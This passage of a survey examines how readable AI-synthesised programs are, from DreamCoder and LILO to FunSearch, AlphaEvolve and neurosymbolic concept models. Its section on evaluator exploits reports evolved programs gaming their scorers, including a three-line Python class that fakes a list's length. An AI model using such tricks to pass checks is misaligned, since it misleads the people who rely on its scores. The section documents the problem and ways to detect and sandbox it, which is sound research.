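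Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) tried to automate that step with *LILO*. LILO builds a library much as DreamCoder does, then gives a language model each new routine with examples of its use and asks it to name and describe the routine. One routine, `fn_42`, matched "a", "e", "i", "o" or "u", and the model called it `vowel_regex` (a "regex" is a pattern for matching text). Later routines, including one the model called `replace_consonant_with_substring`, could then refer to vowels by name.

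LILO's designers added the names because unnamed routines had made its performance worse. LILO also uses a language model, OpenAI's Codex, to write programs, and in tests without any other kind of search, Codex solved these shares of new problems:

| | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex without a library | 76% | 89% | 32% |
| Codex with unnamed routines | 53% | 86% | 21% |
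| Codex with named and described routines | 63% | 88% | 21% |

These are averages of three runs that varied a lot, so the smaller differences mean little. On text editing, adding names reversed less than half of the drop in score caused by the unnamed routines. The library helped when LILO also searched systematically through combinations of routines. Its score on drawing then rose to 49%, against 38% for Codex with the same kind of search and no library. The experiment measures how well a language model used the routines, so it is only indirect evidence about human readers, though people would plausibly also struggle with code full of names like `fn_42`.

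Automatic names and descriptions can be wrong. In the drawing library, the description of one polygon routine mentioned a length that doubles, although the length is constant. Grand and colleagues blame errors like this for the lack of improvement on drawing. A false description could be worse for a human reader than none, because it gives them a reason to skip the code. The descriptions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models would presumably make fewer such mistakes. LILO also rebuilds its library from scratch in every round, which removes poor routines, but readers then have to relearn any routines that change.

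### AlexNot: search with no neural network

Both DreamCoder and LILO use neural networks to guide the search. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) tested how far their program, AlexNot, could get without a neural network on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, so nobody can program the answers in advance, but all the rules draw on ideas nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting, and same versus different.

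AlexNot looks for programs that compress the example grids well, trading errors against length as in the two-part formula. It uses an *evolutionary search*, which keeps a pool of candidate programs, makes altered copies, and retains the ones that score best. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search by detecting the kinds of basic regularity that the puzzles rely on. AlexNot outputs a range of candidate answers weighted by probability, rather than a single best one.

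AlexNot scored 13.33% on the benchmark's public evaluation set, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035. Case and Danger compare this with the top three entries in the 2025 competition, which its organiser, ARC Prize, lists at 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, with a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. On those figures, AlexNot would rank just above the third-place entry at less than one five-thousandth of the price. The comparison somewhat favours AlexNot, because the competition scores are for private puzzles that the entrants couldn't see, whereas anyone can study the public set while developing a system.

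Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025 with a score of 24.0%. The combined system scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The two scores may come from different hidden puzzles, so the gap is a rough guide to what AlexNot added, but it suggests that the symbolic search solves some puzzles the network misses. A variant called AlexNot-ODE recovered known differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy measurements.

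The 13% score at this price is impressive evidence that symbolic search alone can do some general reasoning. It is still far behind what systems with language models achieve. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports 95% for an evolutionary search that uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Case and Danger say they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and they call AlexNot a proof of concept.

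They also describe its reasoning as "100% human-readable". In one sense this is true by design, because AlexNot has no trained weights and every step it takes is a step in code. That is close to what Lipton called decomposability, in which each part has an intuitive meaning. Readable code doesn't guarantee that someone can quickly predict which grid a program will produce. The rightmost-zero program, which has only three operations, is also fully readable in this sense.

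ARC puzzles also make the programs easier for a person to read. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, so the reader usually knows the right rule already and only has to recognise it in the code. When AlexNot gets a puzzle wrong, the reader can see which rule it applied instead, which is useful information that is hard to get from a neural network. A program for a problem the reader can't solve would be much harder to check. AlexNot also keeps several weighted candidates, so the reader may have more than one program to understand, although disagreement among them is a useful sign that the answer is in doubt.

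### A language that nobody designed

AlexNot and DreamCoder both start from operations that people wrote. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, the Neural Language Interpreter (NLI), that learns its own operations during training. One neural network takes a set of examples and produces a program, which is a sequence of numbered tokens. A second network, the executor, carries out the tokens one at a time on a new input. The two networks train together on examples that nobody has labelled with programs, and a penalty for using many different tokens encourages NLI to reuse the same few.

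Ordinary neural-network training makes small adjustments, which is a problem when a program must use either one token or another. NLI solves this by using blends of tokens during training and gradually sharpening each blend until it is close to a single choice. The blends also let NLI revise a program after training. If the first program doesn't fit the examples, NLI adjusts the blends until the fit improves.

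Macfarlane and colleagues trained NLI on lists shifted one to five places to the left, then tested it on shifts of six to ten places. NLI got 99% right, while the other neural systems tested got at most 3%. In training, it had learned to use token 231 to shift a list one place and token 476 to shift it two. To shift a list eight places, it used 231 four times and 476 twice. Without the discrete tokens, performance on new kinds of problem fell almost to zero.

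So NLI can recombine known steps to solve new problems, which is one of the main advantages people expect of programs, but it is still not readable. Nothing about the number 231 suggests moving a list. The researchers could decode it because they had set the task and knew the right answer each time. The weights of the executor network determine what 231 does, and 231 might do something else to a list unlike those in the tests. NLI also runs the adjusted blends directly instead of rounding them to whole tokens, so the printed sequence may only approximate what the executor receives.

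NLI is still limited to simple programs. Its operations can't take a number as an argument, as in "add k", and its programs can't branch. If later versions remove these limits, their programs will presumably be harder to decode than one that only repeats 231.

### How much of the legibility comes from the designers

Compare NLI's tokens with a program in the DSL of DeepCoder, an established benchmark on which Macfarlane and colleagues also tested NLI:

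```
start       [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]
Sort        [1, 1, 3, 4, 5]
Map(+1)     [2, 2, 4, 5, 6]
Filter(>3)  [4, 5, 6]
Sum         15
```

Most programmers can read this at a glance because a person chose to include a sorting operation and named it `Sort`. If the operations had numbers instead of names, the program would be about as uninformative as NLI's. But it would be much easier to decode, because each operation would still be defined in a few lines of ordinary code that a reader could look up and a mechanical check could use. Token 231 has no such definition, only a network that responds to it. People or language models can use a DSL's exact definitions to restore missing names later, with some mistakes.

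Designers also decide what the programs operate on. In *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Joffe and Eliasmith (2026) built a DSL for ARC puzzles whose programs operate on objects. People also see shapes in the grids, so a program about shapes is easier to follow than one about individual squares. According to Grand and colleagues, leaving out one important operation can make a problem unsolvable, and including too many makes the search hopeless, so designing a DSL is slow work for experts. The work has to be repeated for each new kind of problem.

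DreamCoder provides the best evidence that a readable vocabulary doesn't always need a designer. In one experiment, Ellis and colleagues gave it little more than a few primitives from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp and a way to write loops. After about five days on 64 processors, it had solved all 20 of its practice problems and reinvented `map` and several other standard tools of modern programming. In the physics experiment, it learned 93% of a set of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, and found a general form of the inverse-square law, which covers both gravity and electric force. Nobody had put these ideas into the language. DreamCoder found them through compression because they make many programs shorter, which is probably part of why people find them useful too.

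However, people chose the problems. The 20 tasks were typical of introductory programming courses, and the physics came from revision sheets for school and medical-school exams. Teachers and physicists had already organised both subjects around the concepts that DreamCoder recovered. Its drawing library contained routines for polygons, circles and spirals because those were the shapes in its training pictures. On problems that people don't yet have good concepts for, the same method could produce an equally compact and exact library in which a reader would recognise very little.

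## Programs evolved by language models: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

DreamCoder had to build its own vocabulary of routines, which it left unnamed. A language model is trained on a vast number of human-written programs, so its code tends to have familiar structure and sensible names. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind built FunSearch, which uses a language model to search among programs in Python, a general-purpose language, instead of a small DSL. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, followed in 2025. The claim that programs found this way are easy to understand goes back to FunSearch.

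### How the loop works

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied FunSearch to the cap set problem, which is its best-known test. The problem concerns strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different strings form a line if, at every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of strings that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one. For n = 2 there are nine strings, and the largest cap sets have four, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to n = 6.

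A person writes most of the program in advance:

```
to build a cap set:
    chosen = nothing
    repeat until no more strings can be added:
        among the strings that would not complete a line,
        add the one with the highest priority
    return chosen
```

FunSearch evolves only the function that assigns the priorities. The first version gives every string the same priority. If ties go to the string that comes first in numerical order, the program ends up choosing exactly the strings made of 0s and 1s, which for n = 8 is 2^8 = 256 strings. The search then repeats these steps:

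1. FunSearch draws two earlier priority functions from a database, favouring high scorers.
2. It puts both into a prompt, the worse one first, under the names `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`. The prompt ends with the first line of an unwritten function, `priority_v2`.
3. A language model writes the new function.
4. The evaluator runs the whole program and counts the strings in the resulting cap set. It rejects programs that crash, take too long or return an invalid set.
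5. The surviving programs enter the database with their scores and can become parents in later rounds.

The language model was not specially trained on these problems, and the published results took around a million samples. The method can work even if most of the model's suggestions are useless, because the evaluator filters them out.

The database is split into several separate populations, or "islands", so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search. Every four hours, FunSearch clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from a top program on a surviving island. Within an island, it groups programs that score the same on every test input. It picks a group with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the group's score and T controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. Within the group, it favours shorter programs. Length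 therefore matters only between programs with identical scores. FunSearch would favour a much longer program that did only slightly better, while a search that minimised total description length would reject it.

### What mathematicians learned from the code

For n = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 strings, beating the previous record of 496. Only four of 140 runs found one that large. The function that produced the set compares digits at matching distances from the two ends of the string. Simplifying this function by hand gave the researchers an explicit description of the set.

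Reading the code was even more useful on a related question, which is how fast the largest cap set grows with n. The growth is roughly like C^n for some constant C, and mathematicians had shown that C lies between 2.2180 and 2.756. They raise the lower bound using *admissible sets*, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found an admissible set of length-12 strings that raised the bound to 2.2184. When the researchers read its priority function, they noticed that it treated the twelve positions as four groups of three. They then checked the set itself and found that rotating the digits within any one group left it unchanged.

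They then restricted FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry. That made the search space much smaller, so FunSearch could handle strings of length 24, and the bound rose to 2.2202. More than four-fifths of the total improvement came after someone had read the code. This is strong evidence that the readers had understood something real, because they used their interpretation to decide where to search next and the search succeeded.

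FunSearch also produced rules for packing items into bins as the items arrive. The standard best-fit rule puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. Several of FunSearch's rules do this only when the item almost exactly fills the bin. Otherwise they usually choose a bin with more space, which avoids leaving small gaps that are hard to fill. On sequences of 100,000 items, a rule found by FunSearch used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit. A warehouse manager could understand and apply the idea, although the researchers, not the language model, wrote the explanatory comments in the published code.

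Romera-Paredes and colleagues concluded that the programs "tend to be more interpretable than raw solutions". Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), in *FunSearch*, an article for a general audience, went further and said that FunSearch "isn't a black box". They quoted Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who worked on the project, as saying of the solutions, "When I study them, I learn something." But being more interpretable than a raw solution is a weak test. The set of strings of length 24 has 237,984 members, and nobody would expect to learn much by reading them. The programs were also short, and their readers included a leading expert on the problem.

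### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve uses the same basic loop on much larger programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, include this comparison:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
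| Language-model samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Goal | One score | Several scores at once |

One of AlphaEvolve's first results was a new way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square grids of numbers). The schoolbook method uses 64 multiplications, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice reduces that to 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a method using 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. Anyone can confirm that the method works by expanding the algebra, without seeing the program that found it.

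In another early application, AlphaEvolve wrote a rule that helps Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been running for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. It described the rule as simple and said that, because it is readable code, engineers can interpret and debug it, predict what it will do and deploy it easily. Legibility matters for the evolved program itself here because Borg keeps using it to assign jobs, whereas in the matrix case people can discard the search program once it has found the multiplication method.

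### Evolving a searcher or a solution

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that the most effective approach often produced the least readable programs. In what they call *search mode*, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a mathematical object instead of building one directly. Each program gets the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on it, and is scored on the quality of the best object it finds.

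This saves money because a call to a language model costs far more than testing a candidate object, and one call can produce a program that tests millions of them. The final result often comes from a chain of such programs, some making large improvements early and others making fine adjustments near the end. A reader would have to understand the whole chain to understand how the search succeeded. Georgiev and colleagues report that these programs are hard to interpret, but that people can still study the final object. On one problem in number theory, an object found this way inspired a new paper by Tao.

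For more general results, the researchers used *generalizer mode*, in which AlphaEvolve has to write one program that works for problems of every size. They tried this on Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a three-dimensional grid. The grid has p points along each side, where p is a prime number, and lines that leave one face re-enter at the opposite one. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. AlphaEvolve found a construction for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. It needs at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, slightly fewer than the best earlier construction. For p = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points in the grid. The construction was clear enough for another AI system, Deep Think, to prove that the formula is right.

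The four-dimensional version had a deeper explanation that wasn't apparent from the code. Deep Think's proof connected the construction to elliptic curves, a major topic in number theory, and the mathematicians had to check that proof by hand. They also noticed that most of the construction matched a published one.

For a related problem about Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve produced a construction from complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse even with Deep Think. The mathematicians used this construction as a starting point. They replaced the surfaces with simpler ones and added a probabilistic argument, which gave a clearer construction and a better result than AlphaEvolve's.

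AlphaEvolve produced more interpretable programs when it had less information. Georgiev and colleagues showed it earlier solutions only for small cases, which seemed to encourage programs based on a general idea. Even so, a pattern that works on every case tested may fail on others. In *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) prove that one such pattern works in general. AlphaEvolve had suggested ways of ordering n items that had a desirable structure for the values of n they tested. They also found that, when n is a power of 2, the orderings have a simple property already known in mathematical finance. They call the situation "unusual", which suggests that most patterns of this kind don't lead to a theorem.

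### Programs that exploit the evaluator

The evaluator rewards whatever its code measures, which may not be what the user intended. Georgiev and colleagues saw programs exploit this when a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at selected points. For example, if a function must always be positive but the evaluator tests it only at whole numbers, cos(2πx) passes because it equals 1 at each of them, even though it falls to −1 halfway between. Programs also exploited evaluators that relied on a cheap language model's judgement.

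Because a language model writes the candidates, they can also interfere with the scoring code in more inventive ways. In a study of 11 mathematicians who ran over 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, describe a program that created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. A simple version of this trick takes three lines of Python:

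```
class LongList(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000000
```

If the evaluator counts the points in a solution by taking the list's length, an empty `LongList` scores a million. A programmer who read these lines would spot the problem immediately, which is an advantage over a neural network that had learned to exploit its training signal. But this advantage depends on someone reading the code. The programs in the study were often thousands of lines long, a single experiment could produce tens of thousands of them, and some of the mathematicians rarely wrote code. They mostly judged progress from charts of the scores and from the mathematical objects the programs produced, including pictures of them. Bäuerle and colleagues agree that this is more efficient than trying to understand every program. As a result, though, the code's legibility did little in practice to help people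 catch exploits, which they usually noticed through suspicious results.

The designers also gave users an AI reviewer that checked each evaluator for known loopholes before an experiment. It caught common problems, but new exploits still often appeared during the search.

More recent systems restrict candidate programs' access to information about the evaluator. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the single request to a language model with an agent that runs its own experiments before submitting each program. In the packing and scheduling tasks, the agent never sees the test cases used for scoring. It also doesn't see its program's printed output during scoring or the full text of error messages, since a program could use either to pass the agent information about the test cases. Even with these limits, the agents wrote better programs than both an open-source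 version of AlphaEvolve and the same agents without experiments.

### EvoTrace: what changes during a search

One mathematician in the AlphaEvolve study couldn't tell whether a good result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoTrace, a dataset of complete records from 121 searches, to answer such questions systematically. Each search ran for 100 rounds, and together they covered four open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve, five language models and 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming.

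In a typical run, about 30% of the lines added to a program restored code deleted from its ancestors. One program, for example, used a setting of 0.99992 to control how quickly its search settled down. The language model changed it to 0.99988, but the old line came back a few rounds later, then disappeared and returned again. The 30% figure is presented as a count of lines identical to deleted ones, but according to an appendix it also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing. The share of exact restorations may therefore be lower.

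Pelleriti and colleagues also went back to 36 moments when a search had reached a new best score and, for each, gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran but almost never matched the original, and their scores were typically 76% of the original's. Much of the improvement thus came from what was already in the prompt, including the parent programs, and many different programs could produce it.

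A third experiment separated a program's structure from the numbers in it. The researchers took programs from the middle of mathematical searches and, without changing the algorithm, used a standard optimisation method to look for better values for up to eight constants, such as step sizes. The method was allowed 24 attempts. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the full search. In the most extreme case, the full search had reached a score of 0.521, while tuning a program from the middle of it gave 0.886. Many of the programs found later in these searches were apparently no better than earlier ones with a few numbers adjusted.

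The odds of improving the score were about 1.5 times as high for edits that replaced a core part of the program as for other edits. But changing constants was by far the most common type of edit.

For the competitive programming tasks, the searches used public test cases, and the researchers later scored the programs on private ones. In 9 of 30 comparisons, a program that had improved on the public tests had become worse on the private tests, so an explanation of its improvement would only describe a coincidence in the public tests.

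### Reading meaning into a winning program

These results suggest that readers should be cautious about treating the details of an evolved program as discoveries. A constant of 0.99992 may just be where the search stopped, like the threshold of 75 in the mouse program. A complicated step may be left over from a parent program because it never lowered the score enough for the search to remove it. If many different programs score nearly as well, an idea that appears in only one of them is unlikely to be the reason for that program's success.

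A reader can still predict what the program will do, because the code determines its output exactly. It is harder to work out *why* the program does well, and so what to expect on a new kind of problem. Clancey's team had a similar problem with MYCIN, whose rules didn't record what each condition was for, but they could ask the doctors. With an evolved program, the reader can instead run experiments, such as deleting a step, tuning the constants, repeating the search or testing the program on fresh data. The cap-set symmetry passed a demanding test of this kind because it helped find much larger sets, and the Bruhat pattern has been proved.

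EvoTrace did not directly study FunSearch or AlphaEvolve. Its searches lasted 100 rounds, whereas FunSearch used about a million samples, and a longer search might find new algorithms that tuning can't match. But it does show that a high score and readable code don't prove that a program contains a new idea.

### Selecting for simplicity

An obvious way to limit unnecessary details in programs is to reward short ones. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, a study of rock-paper-scissors. They had records of 411 people playing 300-round games against simple computer opponents, most of which followed patterns that a player could learn to exploit. They collected similar games from four language models, then used AlphaEvolve to search for programs that predict each player's next move from earlier moves.

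The evaluator gave every program two scores. One measured how well the program predicted moves in games it had not been fitted to. The other was *Halstead effort*, a formula from software engineering that is supposed to estimate how hard code is to understand. It counts operators, such as `+` and `=`, and operands, such as variables and numbers. If a program uses n₁ different operators a total of N₁ times, and n₂ different operands a total of N₂ times, the usual formula is:

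effort = (n₁ / 2) × (N₂ / n₂) × (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂)

The line `x = x + 1` has two operators, used once each, and two operands, used three times in total. Its effort is 1 × 1.5 × 5 × 2 = 15.

For each player, Wang and colleagues kept the programs that no other program beat on one score without losing on the other. Many of these predicted almost equally well but differed greatly in complexity. The researchers found the best prediction score, set aside every program more than 0.005 below it, and chose the simplest of those that remained. (The score is roughly the probability that a program gives to the move the player actually made, so random guessing scores 0.333.)

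Requiring simplicity seems to have reduced accuracy only a little. Before the final choice of a simpler program, AlphaEvolve's best programs predicted people's moves about as well as a neural network did, and they predicted three of the four language models better than the network did. All the chosen programs keep a running estimate of how successful each move has been, and all try to predict the opponent's moves. They differ mainly in how they make that prediction. The program for humans counts how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for Google's Gemini 2.5 models count how often each move follows each other move, and the program for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 keeps an even more detailed table. These three models also won more often than people did, and the programs suggest that this is because the models kept better track of their opponents' patterns.

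This is a much more useful result than a neural network with the same accuracy would have given. Wang and colleagues call the programs hypotheses, not accounts of how people or language models actually choose their moves. They also checked the other programs that made good predictions, and most of those for humans and Gemini 2.5 Pro also modelled the opponent. That makes the result less likely to be an accident of one search, but the programs aren't independent evidence, because the same language model wrote them all. Its training data presumably included a lot of psychology and game theory, so it may have kept proposing opponent models partly because they are common there.

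Halstead effort is also a limited measure of legibility. Changing `x` to `fn_42` throughout a program leaves the effort the same, and a call to a complicated library routine can count as a single operator. The formula mostly measures how much code a reader has to work through, and the study didn't test whether people understood the low-effort programs better. Wang and colleagues suggest that later work look inside the language models for signs of the calculations the programs perform. If a model's internal activity tracked how often each move follows another, that would be evidence for the program's explanation beyond its ability to predict moves.

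## Neural perception joined to a symbolic reasoner

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve ran their programs on inputs that were already symbols, such as strings of digits or records of moves. A car's camera produces only pixels, and nobody knows how to write a rule about pixels for when to stop. The usual solution, as in the program that looks for a cat on a table, is to have a neural network turn the image into named *concepts*, such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and then apply fixed rules to those concepts to get an answer. The rules explain the system's behaviour only if the concepts match their names, and the usual training doesn't ensure that they do.

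### From pixels to an answer

Call the image x, a complete set of concept values c, the rules K and the answer y. The network gives each possible set of concept values a probability, p(c|x). The probability of an answer is then the total for all the sets that lead to it:

p(y|x) = the sum of p(c|x) over every c for which K gives y

A standard test is adding two handwritten digits. Suppose the network gives the first image an 80% chance of being a 3 and a 20% chance of being a 5, and the second a 70% chance of being a 4 and a 30% chance of being a 2. The sum is 7 if the digits are 3 and 4, which has probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, or 5 and 2, which has probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The probability that the sum is 7 is therefore 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62.

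*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) built this calculation into a programming language. The rule for addition takes one line, and the training data consists of pairs of images labeled only with their sums. If the correct sum is 7, training should raise p(7). Moving a little probability from 5 to 3 for the first image raises p(7) by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the amount moved, because the second image has a 0.7 probability of being a 4, which goes with a 3, and a 0.3 probability of being a 2, which goes with a 5. DeepProbLog uses the rules to calculate these rates of change, and standard methods then adjust the network's weights, so the network gets feedback on each digit from the sum.

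The sum can have a huge number of terms. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are about two million possible sets of values. DeepProbLog reduces the work by rewriting the sum in a more compact form. The language Scallop (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) can instead consider only the most probable derivations of an answer, and by default it uses just one.

The combination can learn from little practice. In a maze game based on Pac-Man, Li and colleagues used a network to identify what was in each square and a few rules to find a path that avoided enemies. The only feedback was whether the player reached the goal. After 50 practice games, the system succeeded 99.4% of the time, while a purely neural system reached 84.9% after 50,000.

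### Right answers from wrong concepts

XOR is a rule that takes two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose a network reads images of handwritten 0s and 1s for this rule, but mistakes every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0:

| True digits | Correct answer | Network's reading | Answer from that reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
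| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The system gives the right answer every time, even though the network misreads every digit. The table covers all possible cases, so neither more training data nor a larger test could reveal the error. Reusing the network with a rule for addition would reveal it, because the system would then add two 0s and get 2.

Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*, when a system's answers are correct and follow from its rules but its concepts are wrong. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from driving. If the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, a network can report pedestrians as red lights and the car will still stop, but its explanation will cite a red light that isn't there. If engineers put the same network in an ambulance that is allowed to run red lights in an emergency, the ambulance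 could follow its rules and still drive on with people in the road.

The 2023 analysis also gives a way to count shortcuts. It assumes that each image has one true set of concepts, g, and that the rules give one answer for each set. A way of reading images is then a function α that turns true concepts into reported ones. It fits the training data perfectly if

K(α(g)) = K(g) for every g in the training data

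The correct reading always passes this test, and any other reading that passes is a shortcut. The number of shortcuts depends partly on the rules and the data. If the task is addition instead of XOR, for example, swapping 0 and 1 fails. If the only training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network could read the first pair as 3 and 6 and the second as 1 and 4. The network's design also matters because it limits which readings are possible, and the training objective matters because it can penalise some of them.

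*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) includes a tool that does this count before anyone trains a network. For the XOR of three bits, it finds 24 readings that give the right answer on every input, only one of which is correct. The 24 are the six ways to order the bits, each combined with the four ways to flip an even number of them. With a single training example, the number rises to 192.

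Networks take these shortcuts in practice. In the 2023 study, Marconato and colleagues trained models on three-bit XOR and gave them the true bits as input, so there was nothing difficult to recognise. With each of three neurosymbolic methods, all 30 models that solved the task misreported the bits. On digit addition, between 83% and 100% took a shortcut, even though the training data included every pair of digits.

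None did so when the researchers made the models process each bit or digit separately. That works for three bits if the same network reads all of them, because flipping all three changes the XOR. It wouldn't work for two, as the table shows.

### How bad the concepts are

Bortolotti and colleagues' benchmark, rsbench, scores answers and concepts separately. The table gives DeepProbLog's results on three rsbench tasks and the 2023 study's results on real driving scenes. The scores are F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a system misses something or reports something that isn't there.

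| Task | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Adding digits, with few training pairs | 94 | 6 |
| Finding patterns in coloured shapes | 87 | 25 |
| Simulated driving | 80 | 49 |
| Real driving | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Real driving, trained with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The digit task is close to a worst case, because its designers chose the training pairs to allow shortcuts. The real driving task is more informative. Some of its 21 concepts are hard to detect, and a network trained only to recognise the concepts scored 60.3. So the gap between 39.4 and about 60 is a better estimate of the harm from training on answers alone than the gap between 39.4 and 100.

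Bortolotti and colleagues also tested the ambulance scenario in simulation. Under the new rules, DeepProbLog's score for answers fell from 80 to 62, while an ordinary neural network's fell much further, from 93 to 47. A system built on CLIP, a large pretrained image model, had no explicit rules but fell only from 90 to 81, so in this test good pretrained perception helped more than rules did.

### Remedies and what they cost

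The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in the training images. On real driving scenes, this raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the answer score by 3. Labelling is expensive, and in the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labelling every combination of concepts. The driving dataset has only about 16,000 training images for two million combinations, though not all of those can occur on a road.

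Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, label only a few examples of each concept and have the network classify new images by their similarity to those examples. This requires the network to represent images of the same concept similarly. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), a later overview, reports that neither full labelling nor labelling a few examples prevented all shortcuts on real driving scenes.

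Another remedy is to train one network on several tasks, since a wrong reading that works for one may fail for another. In a small experiment in the 2023 study, models trained only to add digits had concept scores of about 0, those trained only to multiply scored between 38 and 78, and those trained to do both scored at least 98. But this approach requires finding suitable tasks and collecting answers for them.

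Surviving shortcuts are also easy to overlook. With the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2, a network could swap 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 without changing any sum or product. The 2025 overview wrongly states that only the correct reading of these pairs gives both the right sums and the right products. Adding the pair 3, 4 would expose the swap, because the network would read that pair as 2, 5 and get a product of 10 instead of 12.

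If nobody can remove the shortcuts, a system can at least report low confidence in the concepts they affect. One method trains five to ten networks to give the right answers while identifying the concepts as differently from one another as possible. If some networks classify a pedestrian as a red light and others don't, their average prediction is uncertain. If the task allows only one interpretation of a concept, their predictions will match. This shows people which concepts to label first, but it doesn't correct any of them, and it multiplies the computation needed for training.

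Most existing systems can't express this uncertainty properly because they estimate each concept independently. In the XOR task, a network given a 1 and a 0 should assign a 50% chance to "1, 0" and 50% to "0, 1". If it gives each digit a separate 50% chance of being a 1, all four combinations get a 25% chance, including "0, 0" and "1, 1", which lead to the wrong answer. Training penalizes those wrong answers, and the network can avoid the penalty only by becoming certain of one reading. Van Krieken and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, show that such models become confident in the swapped reading.

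Swapped concepts are at least easy to repair once someone finds them. A few labelled images would reveal that the XOR network has 0 and 1 the wrong way round, and an engineer could swap the names. But if a network has merged several concepts into one, renaming can't separate them. In the restricted addition task, for example, DeepProbLog used only about half of the ten digits.

### When the system learns the rules too

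So far the rules have been fixed and correct. If a system learns its rules as well, errors in perception can produce rules that are wrong but look reasonable. The 2025 overview describes a system that learns to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd, from data that never includes an even digit followed by an odd one. The system can learn to report odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then subtract the second from the first. This is right on all the training data, but it gives −1 instead of 1 for an even digit followed by an odd one.

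Mistakes in perception can also make a search reject the correct program. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wants to crop photos of people holding baseball bats. The user gives the right output for an example picture, but the object detector misses one of the bats. The correct program then fails to reproduce the user's output, so an ordinary search discards it.

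SmartLabel works with sets of plausible labels instead of single guesses. Suppose a program counts the handwritten amounts over 5, and the detector reads the first amount as 3, the second as 0 or 8, the third as 6 or 9, and the fourth as 7. The count could be 2 or 3, so SmartLabel keeps the program if the user gives either answer. It then asks the user about the readings or examples that would eliminate the most wrong programs. SmartLabel found the intended program in 98% of 112 tasks, with about five questions on average, while earlier methods found it in at most 65%.

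### Concept leakage

A concept can also be accurate and still carry information beyond what its name describes, which researchers call *concept leakage*. Suppose a network outputs the probability that a pedestrian is ahead, and a second, learned layer uses that number to set the braking force. The network might output 0.95 for adults and 0.99 for children. Both outputs are correct when rounded to yes or no. But the second layer can use the difference to brake harder for children, while a person inspecting the system sees only a concept called "pedestrian". If an engineer manually corrects the value to 1, the system may brake as it would for a child.

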